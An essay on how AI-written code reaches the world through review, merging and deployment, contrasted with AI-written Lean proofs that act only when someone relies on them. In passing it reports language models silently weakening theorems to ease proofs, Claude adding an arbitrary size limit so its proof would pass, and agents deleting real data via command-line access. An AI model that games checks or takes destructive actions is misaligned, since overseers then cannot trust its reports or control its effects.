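# AI-Generated Code and AI-Generated Mathematics: How Each Comes to Act on the World, and Where Human Review Comes In

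## Software changes and formal proofs: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write a large part of the world's new software. In the second half of 2026, they also began to settle many mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Programs and proofs are both long texts in which one wrong line can ruin the whole, and computers can do much of the checking.

Suppose an AI system rewrites the part of an online shop's payment software that retries a card charge when the bank's computer fails to respond. The new version passes the shop's automated tests and goes into service. If it has a bug that bills some customers twice, those customers lose money even if nobody at the shop has read the code. Now suppose another AI system proves a theorem in pure mathematics, a computer checks the proof line by line, and the theorem goes into a public archive without anyone reading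 it. Adding the theorem to the archive does not change any bank balance, bridge or aircraft.

Both cases are plausible. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying of AI-written changes to code, "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes). As for the theorem, in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. One of the results is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, that is very slightly faster in theory. Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it soon, but he does expect practical value to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in the papers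 and use them elsewhere.

### How software changes

A program begins as source code, text in a programming language that people can read and edit. Teams keep the shared copy in a repository, often on a hosting service such as GitHub. To change the code, a programmer edits a separate copy and saves the change as a commit, a record of which lines changed, when, and under whose name. AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, make commits in the same way.

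Whoever wrote the commits then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Colleagues can read the diff, then accept the proposal, ask for alterations or turn it down. Opening a pull request usually also starts automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for the payment service might simulate a bank that does not respond and check that the customer pays only once. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and de Moura points out that they miss an error when they rest on the same wrong assumption as the code.

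If the checks pass and the team's rules allow it, a person or an automatic process merges the pull request, which means accepting the change into the shared code. Merging may not affect any customer, because the version customers use can stay unchanged for hours or months. Deployment puts the new version on real systems, where it runs with real data and permissions. In the shop's case, the important permission is the one to charge a card.

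### What a formal proof is

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument in prose and symbols, written for specialists. The author leaves out steps that these readers can supply and relies on results that other people have published. Referees judge whether the argument holds, but they miss some errors. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern observes that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than proofs of false claims. Gwern takes this as support for the view that a proof is mainly a way to convince other mathematicians and give them some insight, and that formal rigor is secondary.

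A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step, and it therefore does not need to convince a reader. People and AI systems write and check such proofs in programs called proof assistants. De Moura created one of these programs, Lean, which OpenAI used for its recent results. Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies have built proof-finding systems on Lean.

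Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. But once somebody has written a proof out in full, a machine can confirm that each line follows from the rules. Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn's Automath had such a checker in 1967, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the CertiRocq compiler.

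The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs is small. In Lean it is a program of a few thousand lines called the kernel, and de Moura stresses that nothing else has to be trusted. The AI that searches for the proof can make mistakes, and so can the tools that fill in routine steps, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. Independent versions of the kernel exist in other programming languages, so a suspicious user can check the same proof with more than one. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot confirm that this statement is the one people care about. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

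Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exact ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line means that for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), there is a natural number k such that n + n equals 2 × k. In other words, adding a natural number to itself gives an even number. The proof starts after `:= by`. Its one line uses n as k and leaves the remaining arithmetic, that n + n equals 2 × n, to a tool named `omega`, whose work the kernel then checks. The name `double_is_even` is only a label. If the statement ended in `n + n = k` and the proof were adjusted to match, the kernel would accept it under the same label, even though the statement would mean only that n + n is a natural number.

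Lean can also express facts about software. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Anthropic's AI model Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from the programming language C into Lean. By de Moura's account, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version that passed the library's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved that compressing a piece of data and decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level. A theorem like this serves as a specification, an exact statement of what a program is supposed to do, and a program is correct when it meets its specification. The theorem covers every file smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, about a gigabyte, whereas tests cover only the files they try. The size limit has no engineering purpose. Claude chose it to let the proof go through, and de Moura thinks a human engineer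 would probably have removed it. The theorem also applies only to the Lean version, not to the C version in everyday use.

For most of their history, formal proofs took too much work to be practical for more than a few purposes. The examples in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* include seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years to verify, and the Feit–Thompson theorem in algebra, which took six years to formalize. Two specialists, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, estimated in 2005 that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal language took a working week.

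AI has greatly reduced the human labor needed to write formal proofs. The CertiRocq developer gave an AI agent a short prompt and some guidance when it got stuck, and within about four days had a checked proof of 7,800 lines, comparable to one that had taken several months by hand. The agent repeatedly wrote part of the proof, ran the checker, read the error messages and tried again, sometimes overnight and unattended. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, it published a Lean proof alongside its 166-page paper. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, supposes that a research page takes 20 times the work of a textbook page. At 40 hours per textbook page, that gives 166 × 20 × 40, or 132,800 hours of human labor. OpenAI's formal check took 17 hours. The comparison is loose because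 it sets elapsed machine time against human working hours, and the factor of 20 is Cook's guess. Even if that guess is ten times too high, the job would have kept one person busy for more than six years.

### How much of each AI now produces

Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported that the tool wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the figure from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 2 ahead of its stock-market listing. By the same account, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

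This share depends heavily on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* earlier estimated that AI wrote nearer to 50% of Anthropic's merged lines, and that the share came closer to 90% only if one included scripts run once and thrown away. By the second quarter of 2026, The Decoder reported, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems, and over 90% with scripts and experiments included, so the gap has narrowed. The volume figures are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported an eightfold increase over 2024 in the second quarter, which would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold by the third quarter, if Anthropic measured both figures the same way. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear.

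Outside the AI companies the share is lower but rising. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an index of AI coding agents, found that 32.5% of the public GitHub pull requests it had sampled up to September 27, 2026 carried an AI agent's mark. A month earlier, Amplifying (2026) had found 21% in a sample of the 600 most recent public pull requests. Both figures are rough, and probably too low because they leave out AI-written changes that carry no mark. Teams on GitHub merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse*, or about a thousand a minute, so a sample of 600 may cover only a few minutes of activity. The share may also vary with the day of the week, since agents open nearly as many pull requests on weekends as on weekdays and people presumably do not.

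In mathematics, the natural unit is the open problem. On December 2, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the preceding few months, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.

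*Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and that the company retracted three papers and revised 14 within a day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI reported full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing time for each result cost between $100 and $1,000 on average. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

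Human mathematicians are publishing more as well, with and without AI help. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before publication, had doubled in some areas in less than a year. It also found that the value of the extra work was difficult to measure.

Both kinds of output, then, are growing much faster than the number of people able to read them. How much do the effects of a machine-written program or proof depend on its correctness, and how much on who reviews it, puts it into use and relies on it?

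## What it means for code or a proof to act on the world

A text can change something outside itself in two ways: a machine can run it, or somebody can rely on it.

An output has an effect by execution when a machine runs it and running it causes the effect. For example, a shop's payment software bills customers by execution. An output has an effect by uptake when a person or system relies on it in deciding or building something, and that decision or product causes the effect. If an engineer leaves a part out of a design because a theorem shows that the design is safe without it, the theorem has its effect by uptake.

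Someone "relies" on an output here when it is part of the reason for what they do. A mathematician who reads a theorem and forgets it has not relied on it. Reliance can be automatic, as when an AI agent picks a formula because a library lists it as proved. An "effect" must occur outside the files and machines that hold the text. Otherwise, every saved file would count as acting on the world, because storing it uses a little electricity.

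Code can have effects when people read it and use its ideas, as well as when a computer runs it. A programmer may borrow a technique from a colleague's code even if the original never runs.

A piece of code or a proof exists once someone saves it and is public once other people can get it, but neither saving nor publishing it runs it or makes anyone rely on it. OpenAI published its October papers, and Aaronson still knew of no direct practical implications of any of them.

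Whether code is correct is also a separate question from how it acts on the world. Hähnle's *Program and Code* (2022) discusses a short Java procedure that takes a whole number and returns the next one. Java's standard whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and if the procedure gets that number it returns −2,147,483,648. The procedure is incorrect if its specification is "add one to any whole number", but correct if the specification is "add one, and wrap around to the lowest number at the top of the range". The computer does the same thing in both cases, so knowing that a program is correct isn't enough to know what it will do to the people who depend on it.

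### Programs as texts and as causes

Philosophers of computer science have long asked how a piece of writing can make a machine do something. Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, traces what happens to one line of a program, `c = a + b`. A program called a compiler translates the line into three simpler instructions: copy a into a storage slot in the processor, add b to it, and copy the result to c. Another program turns those instructions into three rows of 32 zeros and ones. A third loads the rows into memory, where they become physical states, such as electrical charges, that the processor's circuits respond to. Early programmers loaded the digits by hand, flipping a switch up or down for each one.

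Colburn calls a program's text the medium of description and the computer's circuits the medium of execution. He argues that an abstract text cannot move electrons, and so he rejects the popular idea that software is a machine made out of text. In his view, the machine does what the text describes only because engineers spent years designing processors and translation programs to make the two match.

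Others describe the relation differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, James Moor held that people can study any program both as symbols and as a physical pattern, and that every program has some physical form, even if it is only a piece of paper. Nurbay Irmak objects to Colburn's description of software as both concrete and abstract because he thinks nothing can be both. Irmak considers software an abstract thing that people create and that can cease to exist, but that has no location. The argument below doesn't depend on who is right. It requires only that a program can be an abstract thing and also a sequence of physical operations, which most writers accepted, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry.

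This dual nature was also central to an old dispute about verification. James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. A proof could therefore never guarantee how a running program would perform. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument only counts against people who want to give up testing altogether. Hähnle objects that Fetzer confuses a program's text with its execution, and so concludes from the unpredictability of hardware that nobody can prove anything about the text. Both replies accept that proving something about a program's text is different from running it.

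Mathematics also has physical effects, but Hähnle points out that it has them only through an intermediary, either the bridge or car that an engineer models with equations or a computer program based on the theory. He considers the objection that a program also needs a physical medium before it can run, and replies that the steps from program text to running program are now fully automatic. As late as 1982 he was carrying punched cards to an operator's room. Today one click runs the program, whereas no comparable automatic process leads from a theorem to a bridge.

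### The argument

These distinctions support an argument about where people can still intervene:

1. Deployed code has effects by being run, whether or not anyone understands it.
2. A proof has effects only through uptake.
3. So the last human decision about code can come before anyone knows what the code does, while a proof still awaits a decision to use it.
4. So the impact of an output depends on review, deployment and uptake, and not on correctness alone.

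The part of premise 1 about understanding is the easiest to defend. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, Rapaport (2019) recalls teaching a computing course in 1992 with a spreadsheet program he had never used. His assistant told him to type numbers into two cells, then enter an equals sign in a third and click on the first two. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding. Rapaport concludes that a person or machine can carry out instructions without knowing what they are for, provided the instructions are complete.

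He tells a second story to show why completeness matters. His wife once wrote out the steps for her restaurant's morning paperwork and banking, but the list had gaps, so he couldn't follow it without asking why each step was there. Unlike a program that runs, a proof in a mathematics journal has gaps of the same kind.

### One file in four settings

Premise 1 is about deployed code, and the word "deployed" matters a lot. Suppose the part of the online shop's payment software that retries card charges is one file of 20 lines. It has the double-billing bug, which occurs when the bank has already taken the money but its reply was lost. The 20 lines stay the same in everything that follows.

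Suppose first that the file is printed in a book. It can then have effects only by uptake, for instance if a reader learns from it or copies it, bug included. US export controls once treated printed code differently from code on a disk. Colburn describes a book on cryptography (methods for keeping messages secret) that came with encryption programs on a floppy disk. The State Department prohibited the author from exporting the book with the disk, on national security grounds. The author could have exported the book freely without the disk, although the same program text was printed in it. The rule can't have kept much secret, since a reader abroad could have typed the program in, but it did reflect how much work remained to get the program running on a machine.

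Now suppose a programmer runs the file on a laptop with no network connection, with a small program standing in for the bank. The bug occurs and the stand-in records two charges, but no customer loses money. The run may still matter by uptake, because the programmer may notice the second charge and fix the bug. A running program can directly affect only the equipment and accounts that someone has connected it to.

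Next, the team merges the file into a library, a collection of code for other programs to use, but no program calls it. Thousands of computers may hold copies without running the 20 lines. The file is harmless for now, but it is closer to having an effect than it was in the book, because one line in another program is enough to call it. Whoever writes that line may well assume that somebody examined the file before accepting it.

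Finally, the shop deploys the file with payment credentials, the secret keys the bank uses to verify that a request comes from the shop. The same 20 lines now charge real people, and in some cases they charge the same person twice.

Premise 1 holds in a narrower form: code has effects when something calls it and it runs with the connections and permissions to reach beyond its own machine. The file's correctness can't explain why only the shop's customers get hurt, because the file is equally incorrect in the book, on the laptop, in the library and in the shop. Understanding can't explain it either, since the programmer with the laptop may know the file thoroughly and the shop's staff may never have read it.

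An AI agent's code can act on the world without being merged. Many agents have access to a command line, which passes typed instructions straight to the operating system. If an agent writes and runs a one-line command to delete a folder of invoices, the computer deletes the folder at once, with no pull request to read and no new version to deploy. Agents have destroyed real data in this way. The last human decision came earlier, when somebody gave the agent access to the command line and the folder. The CertiRocq developer's agent used the same kind of freedom harmlessly when it ran the proof checker unattended.

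This case supports premise 1 more strongly than the shop does. A merged file sits in a repository where someone could read it before it runs, even if nobody does. When an agent writes a command and runs it immediately, nobody can read it first unless someone has built in a pause.

### When a proof is also a program

Premise 2 appears to conflict with the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches statements in a logic with types in a programming language, and proofs of those statements with programs of those types. A type describes the data that a program takes in and gives back. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" matches a program that takes a pair of items and returns them in the opposite order. Simplifying the proof matches running the program. If proofs are programs, and programs can have effects by being run, then it seems that proofs should be able to have effects without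 uptake.

The correspondence is easiest to see in constructive proofs, which show that something exists by giving a way to find it. According to Pfenning's *Proofs as Programs*, the idea that a proof should represent a construction has been central to constructive mathematics from the start. Per Martin-Löf later developed the correspondence into type theory, and modern proof assistants such as Lean use descendants of his system.

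A theorem that goes back to Euclid, that for every whole number n there is a prime number larger than n, makes a good test. The proof starts with the number n! + 1, where n! (n factorial) is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Let p be the smallest divisor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1. It remains to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n.

- p is prime. If p had a smaller divisor greater than 1, that number would also divide n! + 1, and p would not be the smallest.
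- p is larger than n. If it were not, p would be one of the numbers that we multiplied together, so it would divide n!. It also divides n! + 1, so it would have to divide the difference between them, which is 1. No number greater than 1 does that.

If n is 5, then n! is 120 and n! + 1 is 121, which is 11 × 11, so p is 11. This prime is larger than 5, but the next prime after 5 is 7.

The proof contains instructions for finding p, and they fit into a few lines of the programming language Python:

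```python
from math import factorial

def larger_prime(n):
    m = factorial(n) + 1
    d = 2
    while m % d != 0:
        d = d + 1
    return d
```

The function computes n! + 1 and then tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides it exactly. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, has a similar proof, which defines p as `minFac (n ! + 1)`, the smallest factor of n! + 1. Its theorem states only that p is at least n, although the construction gives a p larger than n. Strickland, in *Euclid's Theorem*, explains a version written in the proof assistant Agda that states the stronger result. In Agda's logic, the only way to prove that p exists is, in some sense, to construct it.

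So this proof contains a program that anyone can run. If a user enters 5, the computer returns 11, and nothing else changes until a person or another program uses the 11. If a company built the function into its products, it would have effects by execution, like any other deployed code. Few companies would want to, because factorials grow so fast that for n = 20 the function already has to find a divisor of a 19-digit number.

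The rest of the proof guarantees that the search always ends and that the answer is always a prime larger than n. A programmer who relies on that guarantee might leave out the code that handles a failed search, in which case the guarantee has had an effect through uptake. Premise 2 therefore needs a correction in light of Curry–Howard. As a reason to believe a statement, a proof has effects only through uptake, but a program inside a proof can have effects by being run, and premise 1 applies to it. Many proofs contain no usable program. For example, a proof by contradiction may show that an equation has a solution without giving a way to find one.

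Checking a Lean file can also run code. In a file from a Brown University course on Lean, the command `#eval minFac 11`, just above the theorem about primes, tells Lean to compute the smallest factor of 11 and display it while processing the file. The same command can run instructions that read or write files on the user's computer. Proof-finding tools such as `omega` are programs too, and a Lean file can define new ones. Someone who checks a stranger's file may therefore be running the stranger's code, with the checking program's permissions, before the kernel has accepted any theorem. That code can do damage whether or not the theorem is true, so there is the same reason to isolate the machine as when testing unfamiliar software.

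Uptake doesn't always require understanding. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that a proof can establish that a theorem is true and also explain why. It asks whether a reader would be satisfied with a Lean-checked proof that P ≠ NP if the reader couldn't understand it. (P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.) A mathematician who wants ideas to use elsewhere would have good reason to say no. An engineer who needs only the theorem could trust the checker and continue with the design, and a codebreaker might need only the method. A proof that nobody understands can therefore still have large effects, provided that some person or system relies on it, as premise 2 requires.

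### Who decides, and when

The main objection to the argument is that someone must decide to deploy code, just as someone must decide to use a theorem. On this view, the contrast in step 3 disappears.

A US appeals court dealt with a version of this objection in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). An order had barred the defendants from posting online a program called DeCSS, which removes the encryption from DVDs. They argued that free speech law should treat code like a blueprint for an engineer or a recipe for a cook. The judges replied that a blueprint or recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to act and does so, whereas code can work after a single click. They accepted that code does nothing until somebody runs it or programs a computer to run it, but they did not think such a brief human step made code purely speech.

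A click is still a decision, so the speed of code does not answer the objection. The judges' remark about programming a computer to run the code offers a better answer. Suppose the shop sets up its systems to merge and deploy any change that passes the automated tests, and its AI agents then produce 50 such changes a day. After a year, one decision has let in 18,250 changes. The person who made it could not have known what any of them would do, because none existed yet. This is a standing decision, which a person makes once and which keeps admitting new outputs until somebody withdraws it.

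Karpathy's habit of not reading diffs comes close to approving code in advance. In a remark quoted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he says he always chooses "Accept All". He may still click each time, but if he always clicks the same button without reading, he decided before the code arrived. The essay adds that he later described a more careful way of working for code he cares about, and that he wrote a serious project of his own by hand, so someone can approve code in advance for some projects and not for others.

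Step 3 holds once standing decisions are counted, but it doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. It also depends on people being able to approve code before it exists, which they can do because a machine can run code that no one has understood. Evidence about actual practice is needed to establish how often people do this and how much is at stake in the software they approve this way.

Standing decisions can apply to proofs as well as code. A company could set up a system to run any program that arrives with a valid proof of safety, and each new proof would take effect with no further human decision. The shop could require a named engineer to read every change to the payment software before deployment, and each change would wait for a person, as theorems usually do. These possibilities suggest a rival reading of the whole argument, in which the difference between code and mathematics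 lies in the arrangements around an output rather than in its kind. Even the court's blueprint fits this reading, since a design file on its way to a 3D printer may need no engineer to understand it. Hähnle counts 3D printing as a step towards making physical objects the way computers run programs, although no machine can yet make everything.

Step 4 holds on either reading. Arrangements determine whether an output has any effect, and correctness then helps determine whether the effect is the one people wanted. The shop's customers would have been better off with a correct file, but only because the shop was running it.

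One weakness of the rival reading, that only the arrangements around an output matter, is that some arrangements are much easier to make than others. Computers that can run a new program are everywhere. A new theorem about prime numbers has no equivalent machine, and somebody usually has to work out what it is useful for first. If only arrangements matter, code that a person must approve before it runs should take effect as slowly as mathematics, and proofs that feed straight into automatic systems should take effect as quickly as code. If a difference in speed remains when the arrangements are the same, the kind of output matters too.

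## How written code becomes running software

After an AI agent writes code, a person can usually stop the code at several points before it affects a customer, but a team can also automate every one of those points. Suppose an agent has written the version of the online shop's retry code that bills some customers twice. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) lists almost the same mistake among the everyday ways agents make software worse. In Hall's example, the agent adds a retry to a payment but leaves out the idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognize a repeated request and ignore it.

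### From pull request to live service

The work starts when somebody gives the agent a task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a developer assigns an issue (a description of a bug or a wanted feature) to GitHub's own agent, just as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and saves its commits to a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the developer. So far a person has only decided to assign the task, and a team can automate that too, for instance by having its monitoring software open an issue for the agent whenever errors increase.

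The pull request triggers the shop's automated tests. Software determines whether they pass, but people decided earlier which tests to require and whether a failure blocks the merge. The tests cover the case where the bank never receives the request, but not the case where the bank takes the money and its reply is lost, so the faulty version passes.

The next step is approval. GitHub lets a team block a merge until someone other than the author has approved the change, and require a particular person's approval for sensitive parts such as the payment code. The approval record doesn't show whether the approver read the change, and people vary a great deal in how carefully they read. A team can also drop the requirement or let a second AI system give the approval.

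A developer then merges the change, or GitHub merges it automatically once it meets the team's conditions. The shared code now contains the bug, but the shop's customers are still using the old version. A build program turns the shared code into a package that servers can run. This step normally involves no human decision and stops only if the code does not compile or a further test fails.

Deployment copies the package to the shop's servers and starts it. It is a separate step from merging, though many teams set it to start automatically after every merge. On May 1, 2026, Railway (2026), a company that hosts other businesses' software, announced an on/off switch for automatic deployment on every service connected to GitHub. If the switch is on, the click that merges the shop's change also sends it to the servers that customers use; otherwise, the click changes only the repository, and somebody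 has to start the deployment later.

The shop can release the new version to its customers in stages. It first directs a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version and compares its error rate and speed with the old version's. If nothing looks wrong, it increases the share. A person can approve each increase, or a program can apply fixed limits and go back to the old version if errors exceed them. The security company CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon, a program that detects attacks on its customers' computers, in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version goes first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

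Code may be installed on every server and still have no effect. Programmers often put new behavior behind a feature switch, a setting that controls which version of a step the running program uses. While the switch is off, the program doesn't run the new code. A manager can turn the switch on for 500 customers, or a program can do it on a schedule, without another merge or deployment. Turning it off again can take seconds.

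From then on, the new code is live. Monitoring programs raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and an engineer on call works out the cause and decides what to do. AI agents now do part of this work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, by an Amazon developer (Somarouthu, 2026), describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model's responses were stalling. Within 14 minutes, an agent had written a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the engineer needed only one sentence to choose the next action. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its operations, and the team can require approval for the rest.

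Others want agents to act on their own diagnoses. Boris Tane, whose company is built on the idea, proposes that agents respond to alarms first, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026) discusses this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and compares it to automating a control system. He worries because he considers the agents doing the controlling to be the most complex software people have ever built.

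The shop could therefore have separate human checks at approval, merging, deployment, each release stage and the feature switch, or none after somebody assigns the task. In both cases the merge puts the same bug into the shared code, and the later steps determine how many customers pay twice.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

AI has sped up the writing of code much more than the release of software. To measure the gap, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records on more than 100,000 developers with confidential usage data on the same developers from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

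Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study because people tend to take up a new tool just as they get busy, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did. The non-adopter had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 12 weeks. They drew the comparison group from the year before because some apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They tracked each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's own earlier average, and based their main estimates on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial period of experimenting was over.

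The method holds up fairly well. The two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption, and Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two products without AI features. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on the number of commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of about 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. The rise for interactive AI agents was 109%.

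| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

A release here is a numbered version of a project, packaged for other people to use. The last row shows no effect for autonomous agents because they could not publish releases themselves. The last column is the rounded sum of the three generations' effects. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the 180% rise in commits.

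Agents often write more lines than a job needs, which may explain part of the fall from the first row to the third. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose six times as much as releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute that gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of the work combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is high, plentiful code could largely replace scarce review. If it is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like two wheels per bicycle frame, and extra code is useless without extra review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

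The model also gives a formula. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by a factor

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity, and 0.75 is the estimated weight of the earlier stage's output. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and G is about 1.54, which means 54% more files (the measured increase was 51%). Using 1.54 as the new A gives 30% more commits (measured: 36%), and repeating the step gives 19% more pull requests (measured: 11%), 13% more projects (measured: 14%) and 9% more releases (measured: 10%). However large A becomes, G never exceeds 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would increase the next stage's output by no more than 59%.

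Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weight to match those same five increases, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They call the model highly stylized. When they applied it to interactive agents, it predicted too little growth in files, commits and pull requests, presumably because those agents also help with the later stages.

Releasing software does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four online marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New Android apps recovered modestly from a long decline, and releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in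 their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or they may be competing for a fixed amount of attention, and it is not possible to tell which from the data.

Premise 1 was about deployed code, which has effects when it runs. These findings suggest that most of the extra code AI produces has little effect of this kind, because nobody releases it or hardly anyone uses it once it is released. But the evidence is indirect. The study counted releases, not lines of code, so each release may now contain much more AI-written code than before. A business like the shop can also deploy several times a day without publishing a release on GitHub. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes many systems that handle money and personal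 data.

The bottleneck may not last either. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between written and released code to narrow if AI takes over more of the reviewing and integrating. The developers in their study had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after a stronger model came out that November.

### What a small first stage saves

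When faulty code does reach users, the damage depends on how many of them get it before someone notices. For example, a service that handles 10 million requests a day might release a new version with a fault that makes 1 request in 1,000 fail. If the team finds the fault after two hours, the service will have handled 10,000,000 × 2/24, or about 833,000 requests, in that time. About 833 requests will have failed if the team released the new version to everyone, but only about 8 if it released the version to 1% of traffic.

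This comparison assumes the team takes two hours to find the fault in both cases, though four failures an hour are easier to miss than 417. Even so, the fault would have to go unnoticed at 1% of traffic for 200 hours, more than eight days, to do as much damage as the full release did in two hours.

Staged release is less likely to catch rare faults. If the fault hit only one request in a million, two hours at 1% of traffic would most likely produce no failures, and the team would then release the version to everyone. A fault can also depend on conditions that do not occur during the early stages. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix Microsoft made in July 2026 to the servers in front of its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The bug was live worldwide for more than three months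 before it took Outlook down for most of November 13. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

### Two failures of human-written software

People can do serious damage with software without AI. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after one of its eight order-routing servers ran the wrong code for 45 minutes. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure when it charged the firm with breaking a rule on controlling such risks.

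According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it never tested the function again. Knight planned to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code. From July 27 it installed the code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one.

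On August 1, orders began to arrive with the reused switch set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it had no working counter. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades involving over 397 million shares.

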